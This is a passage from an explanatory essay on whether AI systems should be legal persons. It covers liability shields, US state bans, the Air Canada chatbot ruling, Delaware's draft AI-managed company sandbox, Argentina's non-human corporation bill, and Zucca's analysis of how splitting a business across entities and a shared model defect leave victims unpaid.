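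Papakonstantinou and de Hert think personhood would make it easier to hold someone liable. Suppose the delivery robot came from a Korean factory, runs on Californian software and uses maps from an Irish firm, under contracts the pedestrian never sees. She would need expensive lawyers and engineers to work out whom to sue. If the robot were a legal person, she could sue one identifiable entity close to home instead of "a string of opaque multinational organisations". They add that the status would be flexible, because tax, employment and competition law could each have its own rules for digital persons, as each already does for companies.

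Papakonstantinou and de Hert are right that the cost of finding a defendant can make a victim give up. But Parliament's plan had largely dealt with this, since the pedestrian could sue the shop alone for the full amount and leave it to recover from the others. A digital person would help her only if it were easier to find than the shop, or richer. They do not explain where its money would come from, and the foreign firms they distrust would presumably set it up.

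They also concede that firms might use personhood to deflect liability, perhaps with self-driving cars or in military operations, and suggest that lawmakers should perhaps drop the option in that case. This is a large concession, because self-driving cars and delivery robots injure strangers who never agreed to deal with them. If personhood is unsafe there, it remains an option mostly for business dealings, where the other side can ask for a guarantee first, as the Tin Council's creditors could.

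### Persons with money or humans attached

AI personhood is still under discussion despite the European Parliament's rejection. Legal Futures reports in *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality* that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has raised it as a "radical" option. More recent academic defenders of AI personhood have tried to supply what the 2017 version lacked.

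Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) describes several of these proposals. Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat personhood as a "flexible bundle of obligations" that lawmakers can adapt to a particular purpose. Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh write that AI agents could be sued in their own name but would then need assets for a court to seize. Baeyaert would recognise AI systems as persons only in certain high-risk fields and keep humans ultimately responsible.

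All three take the divisibility of legal personhood seriously. Two answer the shield argument directly, one with assets that can be seized and the other with humans who stay liable. Both are still open to the liability experts' objection that personhood may add nothing if the money is available or a human is liable anyway.

That objection is weakest for what Leibo and colleagues call the "orphan AI", a system whose owner has disappeared. If the shop has closed and the maker has gone bankrupt, but the delivery robot is still on the streets when it hits the pedestrian, she has no operator left to sue. A robot with its own money would at least give her a defendant. But somebody has to set that money aside while the owner is still around. A legislature that can require this could also require an insurance policy that outlasts the owner, or a fund for victims of orphaned machines. Personhood would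 probably not be the simplest way to organise the payment.

Brensing, an independent researcher who runs a project on rights for AI, proposes a more detailed design. An AI system would run an operating company with a fixed purpose. A holding company under human control would own and supervise the operating company and bear ultimate liability. Brensing reports that a pilot using limited companies in the EU is in development.

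This design answers the shield argument as long as the holding company has money or insurance. If it is an empty limited company, the pedestrian faces two shell companies instead of one. The design also fits poorly with Brensing's reason for wanting it, which is that holding developers and owners responsible becomes a formality once an AI system makes the real decisions. The humans in charge of the holding company would be responsible in the same formal way. Because the operating company is already a legal person, the AI system does not need to become one.

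The legal scholar Simon Chesterman has opposed AI personhood since at least 2020, when he published *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*. In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) concludes that most states could make AI systems legal persons but are not required to, and that for now none should. He cites the 2017 paper for the shield argument. For example, the maker of a driverless car could say that the car should pay, which would be "an empty formality" if the car owned nothing. He also rejects the claim that commerce needs AI persons, because software already makes contracts for people and the law treats it as an extension of the user. Instead, he would make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against possible harm.

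Defenders can reply that Chesterman's example depends on the car owning nothing, which they have proposed to change. But the two sides are closer than they sound. Chesterman would accept special corporate structures for AI systems if they proved necessary, provided that any limit on liability was transparent and subject to the rules for other companies. Brensing wants a company whose parent company is liable. Both would ensure that some money was available to pay damages, and much of their remaining disagreement is over whether to call the arrangement legal personhood for AI.

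### Personhood for the AI's own sake

Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, distinguish "fictional" persons, which the law creates, such as companies, from persons whose rights rest on what they are, such as human beings. For the second kind they use the United Nations' term "legal identity", which a human normally receives through birth registration and which brings basic rights, including freedom from slavery. They argue that courts may find it hard to keep treating some future AI systems as objects. People may want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance, and judges could issue contradictory rulings.

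This may be a good reason to rethink the law one day, but it does not answer the shield argument. A robot with a legal identity could still be too poor to pay for the harm it causes, just as a human can.

It does bear on another part of the 2017 paper, where Bryson, Diamantis and Grant doubted that any robot had moral rights strong enough to justify legal ones. If some future system did have such rights, a legislature could not refuse it legal status merely because insurance is a simpler way to pay victims. The legislature would have to protect the pedestrian separately, for instance by requiring such systems to carry insurance before going out on the street, as human drivers must.

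## Bans on AI personhood and proposals for AI-run companies, 2022 to 2026

Several American states have banned AI personhood, while Delaware is considering a company managed by an AI agent. These policies conflict less than they seem to, because the bans deny personhood to AI systems, while the Delaware plan would make the company the legal person.

### What the bans leave out

In 2022 Idaho enacted a one-sentence rule that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood". In 2023 North Dakota excluded a similar list from its general definition of a person. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, land, bodies of water, plants, animals, the weather and astronomical objects.

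As the lists suggest, lawmakers were thinking largely about nature. Campaigners had been seeking legal rights for rivers and lakes, including Utah's Great Salt Lake. *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a California Law Review article based on legislative history and conversations with state representatives, found another reason. Legislators also judged personhood by genetics, a test they had first used to declare embryos persons, and an AI system fails it because it has no human genes. Neither concern has much to do with who pays when an AI system injures someone.

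None of these three laws assigns liability to anyone. If a delivery robot hits a pedestrian in Idaho, the shop using it cannot argue that the robot is a person and should pay. That rules out the simplest version of the shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant feared. But the pedestrian's claim against the shop or the robot's maker depends on the same negligence and product liability law as before the ban, and neither firm has to carry more insurance.

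Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would deny AI systems personhood, bar them from serving as company directors or managers, and make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. A Kentucky bill announced in September 2026 is meant to stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability. Such a rule could deter a firm's managers, but a conviction would not necessarily pay a victim's hospital bills.

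### Air Canada's chatbot

A firm can try the shield argument without any personhood statute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

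Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

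The decision does not bind other courts, and "separate legal entity" was Rivers's description of Air Canada's argument, not the airline's own wording. But the decision shows that ordinary law can defeat the argument quite easily. Rivers might have had more trouble rejecting it if a statute had made the chatbot a person without specifying who else must pay, as the British order did for the Tin Council.

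### Software in control of an ordinary company

The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that software may not need legal personhood, because it could control a company that already has it. His argument relies on the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules in an operating agreement. In his scheme, a human forms an LLC as its only member and writes an agreement that requires the company to follow a particular program's decisions and to continue without members. After the human leaves, the program decides what the company buys, signs and sues over, although the program itself is not a legal person.

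The human's departure is the weak point because many state laws dissolve an LLC that goes without members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern thinks an operating agreement can override this rule in some states, and he suggests that two companies could own each other if it cannot. Other lawyers, including Matthew Scherer, have disputed his reading of these laws.

Letting software run a company that still has human owners is much less controversial. A 2023 paper in *Science*, co-written by John Nay, argued that nothing in several states' laws clearly prevents it, according to Stan (2026), in *Delaware AIC*. Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, addressed forming a company rather than running one. She told the state's AI commission that an AI agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the rules, Government Technology reported. In San Francisco,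 an AI agent called Luna already sets prices, manages stock and hires staff for a shop, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*.

A company with no members would be worse for the pedestrian than the three friends' company, because a court that pierced the veil would find no current owner to hold liable. She could still sue the founder for carelessly setting it up, but she would have to find the founder and prove the carelessness.

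### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Delaware's plan would let software manage a company but require the company to have an owner. In 2025 legislators asked the state's AI commission to design a "sandbox", a temporary programme in which regulators suspend some rules so that selected firms can try something new. State senator Stephanie Hansen said it would put Delaware "ahead of other states", according to Delaware News. The result was a 36-page draft bill dated 2 June 2026, the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026).

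Under the draft, an existing Delaware company or similar entity would apply to a state committee for permission to form an Artificial Intelligence Company. The applicant would list the laws it wanted to be exempt from, and the agency in charge of each law could refuse the exemption. Criminal and consumer protection laws would always apply. The applicant would have to show that it could shut down the AI agent. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the sandbox would close after 30 months.

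The new company could sue, be sued and pursue any lawful purpose except banking. An AI agent would manage it without routine human supervision and keep a signed record of every action. The company would have exactly one member, which would owe it duties of loyalty and care. If the company lost its AI agent, the member would have to run the business until it appointed another.

During a test, the company could deal only with "counterparties", which the draft defines to exclude individuals. A shop could therefore hire an AI-run company to manage its delivery robots, but a person ordering groceries apparently could not hire one. The company would have to tell the shop about the liability shield beforehand. A pedestrian would get no such notice, although the applicant would have had to describe the risks facing outsiders like her.

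Suppose she wins $200,000 and the company has $50,000. The company's debts are "solely" its own, so the member does not owe the rest just for being the member. If the company was "adequately capitalized" when the accident happened, she also cannot argue that it was just the member's tool or agent. The member loses this protection if it used the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let the company do business that the member should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. She can also sue the member for its own conduct, such as sending the robot out with brakes the member knew were faulty.

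To be adequately capitalized, the company must have enough capital for its business, be able to pay its debts as they fall due, and have assets that exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount. It must also hold at least that amount in cash. The secretary of state would set the minimum, and the draft gives no figure. The pedestrian would have little protection if the minimum were $10,000 and a good deal if it were $1 million. The company may buy insurance against liabilities connected with the member's role, but the draft does not require insurance to cover people the company injures.

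The pedestrian's best chance of being paid may be the clause requiring the member to put in more money "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized" (AIC is the draft's abbreviation for the new company), a duty that a creditor can enforce. The $200,000 judgment leaves the company $150,000 short, so on a literal reading the member must add at least that much. But the draft also protects the member from paying the company's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court could treat the duty to add money as an exception to that protection, which would leave hardly any liability shield, or decide that the duty covers only ordinary funding before an accident, which would leave a substantial one. Legislators should settle this before they vote, since it matters more to victims than most of the draft's other 35 pages.

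Even under the generous reading, she might not be paid. The member must be an entity during the sandbox, so it could be an ordinary LLC whose owners also have limited liability. The applicant must prove at the start that it is adequately capitalized, but it could lose that capital before the accident.

The draft does solve a different problem for victims. Claims such as fraud often depend on what the defendant knew or intended, which is hard to prove about software. Under the draft, a court would presume that the company knew anything its AI agent could work out from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of its actions.

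### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government has sent its Congress a bill that goes further in one respect, by making human shareholders optional. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, reported in July that AI agents or robots could run a "non-human corporation", which could sign contracts and hold assets. The most autonomous version, an organisation based on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger), would still need a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations "at formation".

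Those last two words can be read in two ways. If the promoter is liable only for debts from setting up the company, such as unpaid legal fees, the pedestrian gets nothing from the promoter when a robot hits her two years later. If the promoter remains liable for whatever the company owes, she is better protected than she would be with almost any ordinary company. The narrow reading fits the reported wording better, though Stanciuc was relying on legal analyses of the draft.

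| | Delaware's draft | Argentina's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be sued | The company, and the member in some cases | The company, and the promoter for obligations at formation |
| What capital or insurance stands behind the company | A minimum set by the secretary of state, which the member must top up; insurance is optional | The company's own assets, and the promoter's for obligations at formation |
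| Which human is liable | None automatically; humans remain liable for their own wrongdoing | The promoter, without limit, for obligations at formation |

### A hundred small companies and one defect

Both proposals deal with one company at a time. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank considers the economic question of what happens when owners can create as many companies as they like. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), he treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability and examines when it leaves firms with enough reason to prevent harm.

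Zucca's first concern is that creating an AI entity costs almost nothing, so an owner can split a business into many entities with little money in each. A capital requirement for each entity then achieves little. He finds that owners do not need a separate entity for every robot, since entities with a few robots each still preserve most of the liability shield.

People have used this tactic with ordinary companies. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a New York case, a pedestrian injured by a cab sued a shareholder in ten taxi companies, each of which owned only one or two cabs and carried the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that the complaint did not give sufficient grounds to hold him personally liable, but let the pedestrian amend it. Zucca argues that AI entities would make this tactic much cheaper.

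The obvious remedy is to pool the money of all companies under the same control. This works against splitting a business into separate companies, but it fails if the companies run on the same AI model and a single defect causes accidents at all of them.

In a hypothetical example, a company with $1 million can pay a $1 million claim in full. If its owner instead splits the business into 100 companies with $10,000 each, a victim with a $1 million claim against one of them gets $10,000, or 1%. If the law pools the 100 companies' money, the victim gets the full $1 million.

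If a software update makes every company's robots ignore pedestrians, and each company causes $1 million of harm, the claims total $100 million but the pool still has only $1 million. Each victim gets 1% of their claim, the same as without pooling. The other $99 million has to come from somewhere else, or the victims bear the loss.

The developer of the model is the obvious candidate, because it could have found the defect before releasing the update. Zucca argues that under current rules developers bear only a small fraction of the harm their defects cause. He compares this to securitisation, in which a lender bundles loans together and sells investors the right to the repayments. Like the lender, the developer creates a risk and passes it on, but the victims, unlike the investors, never agreed to take the risk and could not charge for it.

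Securitisation rules often make the lender keep at least 5% of the risk. Suppose a developer likewise bore 5% of the harm. A test that costs $1 million and prevents $10 million of harm would save the developer only $500,000, so a developer that cared only about money would skip it. Zucca concludes that developers should bear nearly all of the loss that the firms using their models cannot pay. If nobody can observe how much safety work a developer does, it should bear the full harm its defects cause. He notes that the 5% rule serves a different purpose, so it shows how far his proposal is from existing practice but is not a precedent for it.

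Capital rules might not fix this either. Insurance regulators may require a firm to hold enough capital for a 99.5% chance of staying solvent over a year. If a shared defect has a 0.3% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the firm can meet that standard without holding any money for it. Cutting the chance to 0.1% would make people safer but would not lower the firm's capital requirement. Zucca therefore wants regulators to judge capital rules partly by whether they reward prevention.

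He recommends adding up liability across entities under common control, making developers liable for harm from defects in their models, and requiring them to hold capital to pay for it. Without the rule on common control, shops could still split their own businesses and use the robots carelessly, even if developers were liable. Developers might also be unable to pay if they didn't have to hold capital.

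Delaware's draft would somewhat discourage splitting a business across several companies. Each innovation needs a separate application, each company owes $1,000 a year in tax, and the committee can reject applicants. These obstacles are probably enough for a small experiment, but most would disappear if legislators later made the new company as easy to form as an ordinary LLC. The draft does not combine liability across companies with the same owner. It also has no special rule for the developer, so victims of a shared defect would have to rely on existing product liability law.

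### The argument over Delaware's shield

Patibanda-Sanchez set out the plan in *Fortune* in July 2026 with Nay, who is also the chief executive of Norm Ai. Stan points out that Patibanda-Sanchez would help run the programme and that Nay's firm is building the technology. Delaware also has a financial interest, because corporate taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. These interests are a reason to want independent advice on the minimum capital, though they don't make the proposal wrong.

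Supporters argue that a legal identity would make an AI agent's actions traceable and give injured people someone to sue, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Traceability would help the pedestrian, who could look up the company and its member in a public filing. But the European Parliament's 2017 list already included a register of robots, which does not require limiting anyone's liability. Much of what the company gives regulators would also be exempt from Delaware's public records law, as Quinn reports, so outsiders would struggle to judge how the tests were going.

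Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield looked too generous and that its supporters had not justified it well enough. Investors in AI-run companies can already get limited liability by forming an ordinary LLC and letting software make its decisions, as long as a human remains responsible. Supporters of Delaware's shield therefore need to explain why the member should have special protection from claims that the AI agent was acting on the member's behalf.

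On 26 October James Comer, the Republican chairman of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, requesting documents on safety assessments and the industry's involvement. His committee's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, announced an investigation into the "potential for harm" and "lack of transparency". Comer warned that the investigation could lead to a federal law restricting what states do with AI. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. In mid-November the proposal was still a draft, which Spotlight Delaware expected to be introduced in the state legislature in 2027.
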